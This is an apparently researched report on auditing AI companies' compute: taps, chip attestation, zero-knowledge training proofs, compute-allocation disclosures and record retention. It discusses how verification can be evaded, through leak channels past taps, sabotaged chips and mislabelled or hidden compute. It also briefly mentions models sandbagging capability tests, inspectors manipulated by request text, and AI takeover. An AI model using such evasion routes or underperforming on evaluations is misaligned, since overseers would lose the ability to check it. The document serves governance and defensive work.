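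Fennimore could instead commit to each batch of attempts before using it to update the weights. A verifier could then load a checkpoint, regenerate some of the attempts and compare them with the record. This would require reproducible inference as well as reproducible training, and an exact copy of the program or model that scored the attempts. Neither Choi and colleagues nor Donaghy and colleagues tested such a procedure.

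## Auditing computations without exposing company secrets

Rerunning part of a training run exposes the developer's weights, code and data to the verifier. Checking how the developer uses a finished model also exposes customers' conversations. Developers have good reason to refuse this access, since anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having paid to train it. But if the verifier relies on the developer's own summary instead, it can't confirm that the summary is accurate.

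Researchers have proposed three technical ways to audit computations without exposing company secrets: checking the data on sealed computers that release only a verdict, using chips that sign statements about the computations they run, and proving mathematical statements about data that stays hidden. The methods differ mainly in whom each side has to trust.

### Recording traffic without reading it

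Cankaya's 2026 MIRI working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system for an agreement between hostile governments. The prover might try to cheat, and the verifier might try to steal the model weights, each with the resources of a state.

The system relies on network taps, which businesses already use to record their traffic. The stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic on its Frankfurt network. In Cankaya's system, the verifier installs taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers, which might contain a few hundred chips, to the rest of the data centre. Every connection out of the group must be tapped.

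The taps send the verifier only a hash of each batch of traffic, which commits the company to that data without revealing it.

The company also needs to know that the taps send nothing but hashes. A splitter, which is little more than fused glass fibres, gives the company a copy of everything the taps send, and the company checks the hashes against its record of the traffic. A company device then re-sends the hashes at its own pace, so a sabotaged tap can't hide secrets in the timing or shape of its light pulses. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device changed nothing.

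### One challenge from start to finish

Suppose Fennimore AI also runs a chatbot, and a hospital asks it to summarise a patient's notes. A later check of this request would go as follows:

1. The request enters the servers through a tapped cable and the summary leaves the same way. The tap hashes both along with all the other traffic, without recognising either.
2. Fennimore and the verifier store the hashes and note when they arrived. Fennimore also keeps the original data and a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
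3. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including those for the hospital's request. It sends its choice over a one-way link to an evaluation environment, a small group of computers inside Fennimore's data centre with no connection to any outside network except a few controlled links.
4. Fennimore supplies the matching data, the manifest entry and whatever it takes to repeat the computation. This includes the weights, the software versions and the number of requests that the chips processed together.
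5. The environment contains at least three separate computer systems. Fennimore trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each system hashes the data again and compares the result with the original hashes.
6. Each system runs the model on the hospital's request and checks that it produces the same summary.
7. Each system applies the agreed rules, such as whether the model is on an approved list and whether the request had a prohibited purpose.
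8. The systems compare their verdicts. If they agree that Fennimore complied, the environment releases only the list of hashes it checked. The verifier never sees the patient's notes.

If the data is missing or does not match its hash, Fennimore has failed the challenge. If the rerun produces a different summary, Fennimore may have lied about the model, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three systems disagree, no verdict leaves the environment and an investigation begins. Someone who sabotaged a system could make it disagree with the others to leak one bit of secret information each time, so both sides have to agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

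Judging the purpose of a request is harder than comparing hashes. Cankaya suggests using AI inspectors for this, but a request could contain text that manipulates the inspector, so the verdict is less certain than the evidence it is based on.

### What the taps can miss

Cankaya asks both sides to inspect only simple parts such as splitters, so that neither has to trust the other's chips. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One known form of chip sabotage changes only the chemical treatment of the silicon and is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

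Rerunning a large model still takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. A small trusted computer therefore sends the powerful chip the inputs but not the answer Fennimore reported, then compares the chip's answer with the reported one itself. Without the reported answer, a sabotaged chip can't fake a match.

Random sampling reduces the work of verification, as it does for chip inspections. If 3,000 randomly chosen records all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of all records are false. A single prohibited request among millions would probably go unnoticed, but Cankaya argues that repeated cheating becomes too risky for a state that wants to keep it secret.

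A cheater could also try to send data past the taps by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could hold such leaks below a few kilobits per second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out the 2 terabytes of weights in a trillion-parameter model would take about 500 years. But the same connection could carry roughly 60 tokens of text a second, which is plenty for someone who wants a model's answers rather than its weights. This gap is serious because Cankaya considers the secret use of an approved model for a prohibited purpose the hardest violation to detect.

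Training is harder to monitor than running a chatbot. The chips in a large training run exchange huge amounts of data over fast internal connections, so the verifier has to tap those connections or treat the whole cluster as one group. It is also uncertain how much of an AI server's ordinary outgoing traffic a verifier could reproduce from the server's inputs, and any unexplained traffic could hide undeclared activity.

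An optional memory test would help find undeclared work. The verifier fills all of a machine's memory with random data, then requests randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. If a hidden program is still in memory, the data won't all fit, and fetching the missing pieces from elsewhere takes measurably longer. Filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, during which they could do nothing else.

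Cankaya wants the whole system, which nobody has built, to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

### Security features in the chips

Another approach is to have the chip produce the evidence. Nvidia's H100 already contains a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects code and data even from the machine's owner. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. It can then generate a report on the software it is running and sign the report with a key that Nvidia fused into the chip at the factory. The developer loads its code and data into the isolated area, and the verifier receives only the signed report. In principle, the report could confirm that the developer ran a certain safety test or did not train on a prohibited dataset.

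Both sides have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and the verifier also has to trust that the operator hasn't broken the protection. Researchers repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's SGX, an older technology of this kind for ordinary processors. A signed report is also useful only if someone has established what the reported software does.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a scale of maturity: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, and speculative. Its ratings for the features most relevant to an audit are sobering:

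| Feature | What the verifier could learn | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment on AI chips | Which code ran, and whether it met an agreed rule | Requires R&D |
| Tamper-resistant operation counter | How many FLOP the chip performed | Requires R&D |
| Separate "guarantee processor" sealed in with the AI chip | Compute used, hashes of the training data, and whether certain operations took place | Requires R&D |
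| Signed reports and licences checked over a network | Whether the chip has valid authorisation to run | Near-term with existing features; requires R&D against states |
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where the chip is | Near-term in software |
| Approval of a training run by several parties' cryptographic keys | That all of them agreed to the run | Speculative |

The low rating for trusted execution environments is partly due to scale. The taxonomy reports that existing versions on AI chips did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, while frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia designed the H100's counters to find software faults, not to resist tampering. By one estimate in the taxonomy, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant counters, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough.

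The guarantee processor would monitor all instructions and data entering or leaving the AI chip, and could erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip if someone opened the enclosure. It is easier to protect than security circuits scattered across the chip, but one successful attack on it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much the processor would slow the chip down.

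### Proving a training step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a statement about data is true without revealing the data. For example, the developer could prove that one training step, run on weights and data with certain hashes, produced new weights with another hash. The developer does the computation and sends the verifier a short proof, so the two sides need no shared evaluation environment.

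Such proofs have two problems at frontier scale. Producing one takes far more computation than the work it describes. zkLLM, one such system, needed 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens once, with no training involved. Existing systems also calculate with exact whole numbers, whereas AI chips round their results, so the proof describes a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed.

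Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a 2026 preprint, cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. They argue that a different design could add only 2% to 10%. It works in four stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the initial weights and the dataset.
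2. During training, its software publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate results for each layer of the network. Taps hash the data passing between servers.
3. The auditor later picks a training step, a part of the model and several thousand numbers at random from the results.
4. The developer reruns that step on its own chips and proves that the chosen numbers match both the published hashes and the declared computation, including the rounding.

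Sampling accounts for most of the time saved. At the assumed proving speed, checking every multiplication in a single training step of Llama 3.1's 405-billion-parameter model would occupy 1,024 chips for about 170 years, while checking a random sample would take about seven hours. Sampling 4,605 numbers from one set of results would almost certainly reveal errors if at least 1% of the set were wrong, but it could miss errors in a much smaller share.

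The taps are still necessary because without them a developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened. The auditor therefore has to trust the taps and the proof software, but not the developer's chips. Besides confirming that the statement is true, the auditor learns only the model's number of layers and approximate size.

The design could also enforce a training compute threshold. Each proof would include a running total of FLOP, and the developer could not produce a valid proof once the total passed a limit fixed in advance. A regulator could then check a figure such as the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP without seeing the model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a check of this kind would cost only $15,000 to $25,000 in proofs, because a few simple tests would expose a larger model, more data or extra training steps. For a broader audit of a $100 million training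 run, they suggest this mix:

| What the developer has to prove | Number of challenges | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six consecutive layers | 100 | $36,000 |
| One complete training step | 10 | $140,000 |

The proofs would cost about $326,000, or a third of a percent of the budget. Most of the added cost comes from making the chips calculate in a fixed order so that the developer can reproduce each step exactly. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that this slowed the training of a seven-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The slowdown grew with the length of the text, and a common way of dividing a large model among chips could add another 6% to 10%. The costs of proving and hashing at frontier scale are estimates.

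The title's claim that such verification "is possible" is premature. The paper acknowledges that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the number formats that AI chips use. It ranks this as the riskiest of 13 open problems, and a fundamental obstacle would require redesigning the method. The paper estimates that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away.

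The design also covers only the initial training of dense models. It doesn't yet cover other architectures, such as DeepSeek-V3's, or reinforcement learning, which Fennimore ran on its second cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with reinforcement learning on maths and code, where a fixed program scores the answers, so the auditor doesn't need proof of how the developer trained a scoring model.

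Proofs may become useful for inference sooner, since a verifier only has to check a sample of answers. Cankaya calculates that 100 of a company's 200,000 chips could produce about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's answers broke the rule they tested. For a model 100 times larger, the same assurance would take about 1,000 chips, if the computation needed for each proof keeps growing more slowly than the model. These proofs would still have the rounding problem.

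### Six layers of evidence

The RAND working paper by Baker and colleagues combines technical checks with evidence from people. It describes six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

1. Security features built into AI chips.
2. Network taps, with secure computers to analyse what they record.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters, whose readings a verifier compares with the declared work.
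4. Programs that protect and reward whistleblowers.
5. Interviews with staff.
6. Intelligence gathering by governments.

Baker and colleagues argue that a full version of any one layer could alone provide meaningful evidence of compliance. Several layers together are much harder to defeat because they fail for different reasons. An engineer can still report a violation that a flawed chip misses, and power readings can still reveal one that a loyal engineer keeps quiet about. If three independent layers each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. Layers provide this benefit only when they cover the same violation.

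The layers are also only "largely" independent. Network taps and analog sensors both need secure clusters to analyse what they record, so a design flaw in those clusters could undermine both. Interviews and whistleblower programs depend on many of the same employees, whom a government could threaten or select for loyalty.

Much of the technical work remains to be done. For chips, Baker and colleagues want open security designs and a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design. For taps, they want software that can verify from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared workload. For sensors, researchers need better predictions of how much power a declared job should draw, and tests for data made to fool a verifier who reruns only part of a job. Until there is substantial progress on these problems, Baker and colleagues expect a determined state could probably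 get around the technical layers.

The layers that rely on people are available sooner and need no new technology. Nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could leak secrets, hinder innovation or concentrate power. They would limit verification to large-scale computing and require several parties to approve any enforcement through the hardware.

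### Prototypes in 2026

Engineers have started building some of the parts. Amodo, an engineering firm, is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The recomputation uses DiFR, which reruns a model to check whether it produced a given answer, allowing for small numerical differences. The firm is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods in real deployments and developing open standards.

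A pilot on one rack can show whether the parts work together and how much they slow down ordinary use, but not whether taps can keep up with a training cluster. Cankaya reports that Amodo is studying whether simple glass splitters, which weaken the light signal, work at the speeds of the fastest internal connections. If they don't, taps may be practical only on the slower cables that lead out of each group of servers.

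Exact recomputation has advanced further. Cankaya has written a program that imitates the rounding of AI chips and used it to reproduce the calculations of a model with four billion parameters. The program is slow, but a verifier who samples only a few records can tolerate that. Exact results matter because any permitted difference between the original and recomputed results leaves room to hide a message. None of these projects tested its method against an opponent with the resources of a state.

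### Domestic audits and rival states

A company and an auditor in the same country need much less of this machinery. A court can punish the company for destroying records and the auditor for leaking them. Both can usually accept a chip maker's signed reports, and a single secure cluster could replace the three separate systems in Cankaya's design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests adapting the counters in existing chips for domestic regulation where operators cooperate, and reserving sealed guarantee processors for international use.

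The commitments may be the most useful part to adopt early. If Fennimore sent an auditor hashes of its logs and checkpoints every day, it would reveal none of their contents and could not rewrite them undetected after an incident. The auditor would still depend on cloud providers' records or reports from staff for anything Fennimore never logged, such as its second cluster.

When rival states verify each other's computations, each has to assume that the other's government and all its companies are working together. A signature from an American chip designer would not reassure China, nor would the United States trust an evaluation system built in China. Each side therefore needs its own equipment inside the other's data centres, guards whom both accept, and inspections of the cables.

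The two sides also need a procedure for ambiguous results. A hash check can fail because of cheating, a software bug or a stray particle that flips one bit in memory. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a training run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B would have 100 to 1,000 silent hardware errors. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such error as a violation, but excusing them all would let a cheater pass off deliberate changes as faults.

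Demand for the stricter kind of verification is growing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that leading AI companies wanted neutral, government-backed checks to confirm that a slowdown was happening, since a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals. Some experts compared the idea to nuclear arms control. Yet the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. States that signed an agreement in the next year or two would have to rely mainly on inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

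## Accounting for a company's whole use of compute

An audit of one training run or one chatbot answer covers only a small part of an AI company's compute use. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which would cover all of it. Each company would regularly report how it divides its compute among uses, and an outside auditor would check the report. The group wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI, a slowdown it calls "pacing", and VCAD would let a company prove that it was doing so.

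### From a log of every job to a published split

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure. A company first builds a database with an entry for every job on its chips. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of job:

| Kind of job | Who started it | What else the log contains |
|---|---|---|
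| Research and development | The employee responsible | Code and datasets, links to any jobs or AI agents it started, and a link to the agent that started it |
| Inference for customers | The customer's access key or login | Model, number of tokens, text of the exchange, and whether the output feeds into training |
| Inference inside the company | An internal access key | The same, plus links to any AI research jobs it launched |
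| Monitoring | The employee responsible | Model, number of tokens, text, and links to the jobs it monitors |

The log leaves out the text if the company has agreed with the customer not to keep it. The log links jobs to the requests that led to them because AI agents now start jobs themselves. If an employee asks an agent to improve a training method and the agent launches 50 experiments, an auditor can trace all 50 back to the request.

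The company then adds up the hours, converting different chips to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The conversion rate can change the result a lot. Suppose a company runs its chatbot on 600 older chips and its research on 400 newer ones. If one newer chip counts as two older ones, research takes 57% of the compute. If it counts as four, research takes 73%. Both rates could be defensible, since the newer chip might be four times as fast at arithmetic but only twice as fast at moving data in and out of memory. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their conversion rates, which would at least make it hard to change them unnoticed.

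Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers label each job as capabilities work or not. Capabilities work includes running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities. A job that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because machines were in reserve, out of service or newly installed.

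Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example, which Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, show before and after a company moves compute away from capabilities research. The figures are illustrative and do not describe a real company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
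| Serving customers, with the output then used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The proposal counts customer output used for training as capabilities work, so the capabilities totals are 66% before and 20% after.

Every two weeks, the company might publish a report that gives this split, explains the method, estimates the error, lists any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had labelled as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen would first include the report in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. Executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from their managers, but the threat of punishment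 would give chief executives and boards a reason to check their own figures.

Finally, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), an earlier set of proposals, would give auditors access like a privileged employee's, so they could check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

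Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before its shares began trading in November. It gives some idea of what ordinary financial disclosure can already reveal. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports these figures, of which the last two rows are the outlet's own estimates:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
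| Serving customers | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

The 66% for 2026 happens to match the capabilities total in Dean and Larsen's "before" example, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic's includes safety research, its employees' everyday use of Claude, and probably idle chips.

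These amounts are also in dollars, which do not convert neatly into GPU-hours for each purpose. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, the company's own software distributes jobs across Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides the cost between training, research and serving customers, so investors see the resulting amounts but cannot examine the accounting method.

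Price differences also make spending a less accurate measure of compute use. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in the Hindustan Times article *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. Suppose a company uses half its H100-hours to serve customers, on contracts signed before the increase, and half for research, on contracts signed afterwards. Research would account for 62% of the cost. Anthropic also pays more for capacity it rents at short notice, and it records the expense when capacity becomes available, regardless of demand.

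A half-year total can also hide rapid change. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which leaves about $3.4 billion of the half-year total for the first. If the split between research and customers changed as quickly as the total, the half-year figures would not describe either quarter well.

A VCAD auditor could still use the accounts to check a company's log. Suppliers' bills show how much capacity the company paid for, so if the log contains fewer GPU-hours than they billed, some compute is missing from it. The prospectus also suggests that moving chips out of research might cost a company less than it seems. Anthropic told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so it could presumably start earning money from those chips quickly.

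### Why most limits would need an inventory

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any verified limit on AI development, short of switching off the chips, would need VCAD. VCAD does not itself limit anything, but a company could evade nearly any limit by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. An auditor would therefore have to confirm both that the visible compute follows the declared split and that the company has no other compute, including hidden clusters such as Fennimore AI's.

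Lifland applies this argument even to rules that do not mention compute. If a rule barred a company from using its newest model internally for several months, the auditor would have to check that no internal job runs that model. The company might also do research with the version it sells to the public and use the results internally, or use a competitor's model. A rule that requires approval for training runs fails if the company can train on unmonitored chips, and a rule that requires software to monitor AI agents fails if the company can disable the software on hidden compute.

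This is a convincing argument for a complete inventory and a reliable job log, but a weaker one for the rest of VCAD. If a rule bars all internal use of a model, the auditor needs to know which models ran on which chips, but not whether each job counted as capabilities research. A percentage would not help much, because the company could break the rule with a tiny fraction of its compute. Cankaya, who designed a verification system for rival states, expects that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would not be enough.

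The AI Futures Project's claims are weaker than "almost any limit needs VCAD." Lifland says that VCAD may be highly desirable rather than necessary for some rules, and treats publication as desirable but not essential. Larsen and Dean say that nearly every approach to pacing would benefit strongly from VCAD.

A cap on capabilities research is the main case that needs the full system, including the classification of jobs, and it is the limit Lifland favours most. He argues that delaying only large training runs would create a "software overhang", in which researchers would accumulate better algorithms and capabilities could jump once a large run was allowed. Competitors might also steal the unused algorithms. A cap on research compute would restrict the experiments that produce them.

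In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), who support a cap, judge it about as good as a lag or slightly better. Under a lag, companies could use only older models for AI research. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a lag has more effect in the long run.

### Who decides what counts as capabilities research

Under VCAD, the company labels its own jobs and the auditor checks the labels. Dean and Larsen admit they have no precise definition of capabilities work. They argue the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use compute labeled as non-capabilities work to make its models much more capable. That is a sensible aim, but an auditor would often have to judge a project before anyone knew what it would lead to. For example, a better method for detecting a model's mistakes could make the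 model safer and also help train a more capable successor.

The rule that mixed projects count as capabilities work makes cheating harder. But under a tight cap, such projects would compete for compute with ordinary capabilities research, and a company might drop the safety projects first.

In August, the AI Futures Project had argued that regulators would find it very difficult to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because companies know more about their own work than regulators do and most projects would probably mix the two. It suggested requiring companies to spend a minimum share of compute on safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. But a company might keep its best models and algorithms out of the experiments to avoid revealing them,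 which would make the safety research less useful. The group therefore proposed starting with a share of about 5%, exempting some material from publication, such as code that reveals a model's design, and raising the share later if this worked.

VCAD relies instead on the auditor and on the published descriptions of 30 projects. Because the projects are chosen in proportion to their compute, the sample should usually include some mislabelled work if there is much of it. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capabilities research was really capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covered such a project would be:

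1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

However, the company presumably writes the descriptions, so outside readers might not recognise the mislabelled project. The auditor would have to examine the project's code and data.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* instead recommends a hard cap on a company's total research compute. This would be easier to audit, but all safety research would count towards the cap. The think tank IFP proposes specifying which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. A company that exceeded a threshold would have an incentive to move resources away from those activities.

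Anthropic already has a voluntary rule that depends on a similar distinction. It announced the rule in November 2026 with Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive. After training a new frontier model, Anthropic waits 14 days before using it for capabilities research, but it may use the model for safety and security work straight away. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post on techtrenches.dev, objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

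### Compute bought elsewhere or reported as idle

Dean and Larsen worry most about two loopholes, mislabelled research and compute outside the company. A company could exploit either without explicitly lying, because once a measure becomes a target, people find ways to meet it without serving its purpose.

Suppose Fennimore AI uses 100 million GPU-hours in a year and reports 15 million of them as capabilities work. It also pays a data company to generate and filter training examples, which takes 10 million GPU-hours on the data company's chips. Including those hours would raise Fennimore's capabilities share from 15% to 23% (25 million out of 110 million). Yet Fennimore's own log could be accurate without including them, and the data company's log would record them as serving a customer. Fennimore could also get research value from compute it reported as serving customers, by training on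 their conversations.

Under the August proposals, companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data from their customers' use. Dean and Larsen would require each disclosure to state that the company was not exploiting these loopholes, so a company that exploited them would have to make a false statement. They would also count customer inference as capabilities work if its output was later used in training.

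An auditor could look for outside compute in Fennimore's invoices, but could not tell from a dataset's price how many GPU-hours went into it. If Fennimore and its supplier both had to publish VCAD reports, auditors could compare their logs. But many data suppliers would probably be too small for the rule to cover, and there would be no invoice for free data or a free model.

A company could also hide research by reporting the compute it uses as idle. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute is idle, which is almost half of a 15% cap. Power meters could help detect this, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones.

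### Better algorithms on the same chips

GPU-hours measure the compute used for research rather than the progress it produces. Two companies could each spend 15% of their compute on capabilities work and progress at very different speeds because one has better ideas. A cap addresses this difference only indirectly, by limiting the experiments researchers use to find and test ideas.

How much that would slow them down is disputed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if compute grew half as fast, the length of tasks that AI can complete would also grow half as fast. But its model assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that use compute, which the paper acknowledges is contestable.

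*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 improvements in training methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among improvements that took significant resources, the compute required doubled each year, which suggests that a cap on compute would matter more over time. Even so, the analysis suggests that caps alone would do little to slow innovation.

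Automating AI research may make the count more informative. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that AI doing AI research was probably the main cause of Anthropic's recent faster progress, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An AI agent's thinking uses GPU-hours, unlike a human researcher's, and VCAD would count them as internal inference for capabilities work. The log would therefore capture a larger share of research as agents do more of it.

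Another weakness of a percentage cap is that it allows more research as the company's total compute grows. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% of the total reduces it by a factor of 4.4, but Anthropic's compute spending grew 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. At that rate, 15% of the total would match the original research spending after about 13 months. Some of that growth may reflect higher prices rather than more compute, so it could take longer for research compute to return to its original level.

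The AI Futures Project's August proposals include a partial remedy. Auditors would measure the capabilities of each company's models, including unreleased ones, with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Regulators would then adjust the compute shares if progress was too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

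Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would add a year before an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. They do not think a year would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up more durable rules. In the August proposals, the group also acknowledges that a constant percentage cap would produce most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, although it considers extra time more valuable later.

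### A 15% cap with a 6% error

Dean and Larsen think that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error in an auditor's check of a company's compute split to about 6%, even under that pressure. This estimate comes from an argument rather than a trial audit.

The effect on a 15% cap depends on what the 6% refers to. If it is 6% of the reported figure, a company that reports 15% might really be using 15.9%, which hardly matters. If it is 6 percentage points of the company's total compute, the same company might be using 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. To be sure the company stayed within the cap, a regulator would then have to require a reported figure of 9% or less.

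Six percentage points is a lot of compute at a large company. If the company had a million H100-equivalents, that would be 60,000 of them. At a typical speed of about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 48 days.

An auditor with this margin of error could still confirm a major change. If a company's capabilities share fell from 66% to a reported 15%, the cut would be more than two thirds even if the true figure was 21%. But the auditor could not reliably distinguish a share of 15% from the 20% in the "after" example.

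More frequent reports would help only if the errors were random. Averaging 26 fortnightly reports, each with an independent error of 6 points, would reduce the error to about 1.2 points. But a company that was cheating would understate its capabilities research every time, so the average would be just as wrong as each report.

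## What developers would have to record and open to auditors

An auditor can check how a company divides its compute only if the company logged its jobs, nobody has altered the log, and the auditor can read it. The same is true of claims about training, safety tests and internal deployment. Proposals for auditing AI companies therefore imply five duties for developers:

1. Record training, testing and internal deployment as they happen.
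2. Protect the records from alteration.
3. Keep them for a set time.
4. Give auditors access to models, documents and staff.
5. Protect staff who speak to auditors.

### Records of training, testing and internal use

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists evidence for each stage of a model's life. From data preparation, an auditor would want a log of what the filters removed and under which rules; from training, the version history of the code and settings; from testing, the raw, unredacted red-teaming logs; and from deployment, logs of the model's use and of any security events. The auditor would also compare release decisions with the company's stated limits and look for cases in which its safety framework stopped or changed a plan. If there are none, the framework may be a formality, or no model may have come close to a limit.

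Internal deployment needs its own records, because a company can use a model internally for months without putting it in a product. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model that does sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. The developer would report which tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how the company has tested its safeguards. It would publish summaries and give the sensitive details to auditors or regulators in confidence. It would also report new benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first.

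Auditors need records to check such a disclosure. If the invented company Fennimore AI says that experts review 80% of the changes to its training pipeline, an auditor needs a log that names each change and its reviewer. The log also has to be detailed, because an auditor who read only "filter updated" could not tell whether someone had switched the filter off. The software-security organisation OWASP, quoted in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), wants audit logs of security-critical actions to include who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what outcome.

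### Protecting and keeping the records

A company that controls its own records could rewrite them after an incident. One protection is a log in which each entry contains a hash of the entry before it. If the company changes entry 40 of 100, the hash stored in entry 41 no longer matches. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), recomputing these hashes shows that nobody has altered or removed a record. But this works only if an outsider holds a recent hash, such as one the company sends the auditor each day. Otherwise, the company could change entry 40 and recalculate every entry after it. The hashes also cannot show that an entry was true when written.

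How long developers should keep records depends on how long a problem can stay hidden. The EU's AI Act already requires automatic logs for "high-risk" AI systems and sets how long the organisations that use them must keep those logs. A frontier developer's training records raise a different problem, because someone may discover a backdoor years after training, and by then the company may have used the model to generate data for its successors. It would therefore make sense to start the retention period when the company stops using a model, not when it creates each record.

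Job logs and approvals take up little space, so developers could keep them for many years. Checkpoints are much larger, but a rule could let developers delete most of them, as long as the auditor chooses which ones to keep. It is harder to set a rule for logs of customers' conversations, because keeping them longer helps auditors but increases the harm from a leak.

### From a question to the evidence

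An auditor usually starts with a question about what the company did. The table lists some typical questions, the records an auditor could use to answer them, and the sources outside management's control that could prove those records wrong.

| Audit question | Record | Who produces it | Independent source that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there an undeclared large training run? | Log of every job, with chips and hours | The developer's cluster software | Cloud bills, power readings, chip sales records |
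| Which model do staff and AI agents use internally? | Internal inference log with a hash of the model version; list of people with access | The team that runs internal systems | Staff interviews; the auditor's own queries to the internal system |
| Did the company run safety tests before that use? | Raw test logs, hash of the tested version, dated approval | The safety team and the person who approved the use | Outside evaluators' dated results; the cloud provider's usage records; staff |
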